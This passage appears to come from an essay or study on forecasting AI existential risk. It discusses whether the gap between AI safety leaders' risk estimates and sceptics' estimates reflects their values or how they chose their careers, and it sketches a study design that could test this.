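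Comparisons between groups don't settle the question either. The median risk estimate among AI safety leaders is five times as high as among AI researchers in general, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety. The leaders' beliefs about the risk could have shaped their careers and values, rather than the other way round.

Other results count against the idea that the sceptics cared less about the danger or wanted AI more. They gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, which would be strange if they were protecting a hopeful view of the technology. One called a 1% risk high, and another said a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. When the sceptics listed the other side's best arguments, they often included the principle that people should be very careful about extreme dangers, even unlikely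 ones. The concerned participants seldom made that argument themselves because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

A proper test of whether values influence forecasts would record people's moral views and their forecasts separately, then vary what they stood to gain from AI and see whether their forecasts changed. Existing studies show that people's estimates resemble those of the people they trust, but not that anyone's values caused those estimates.
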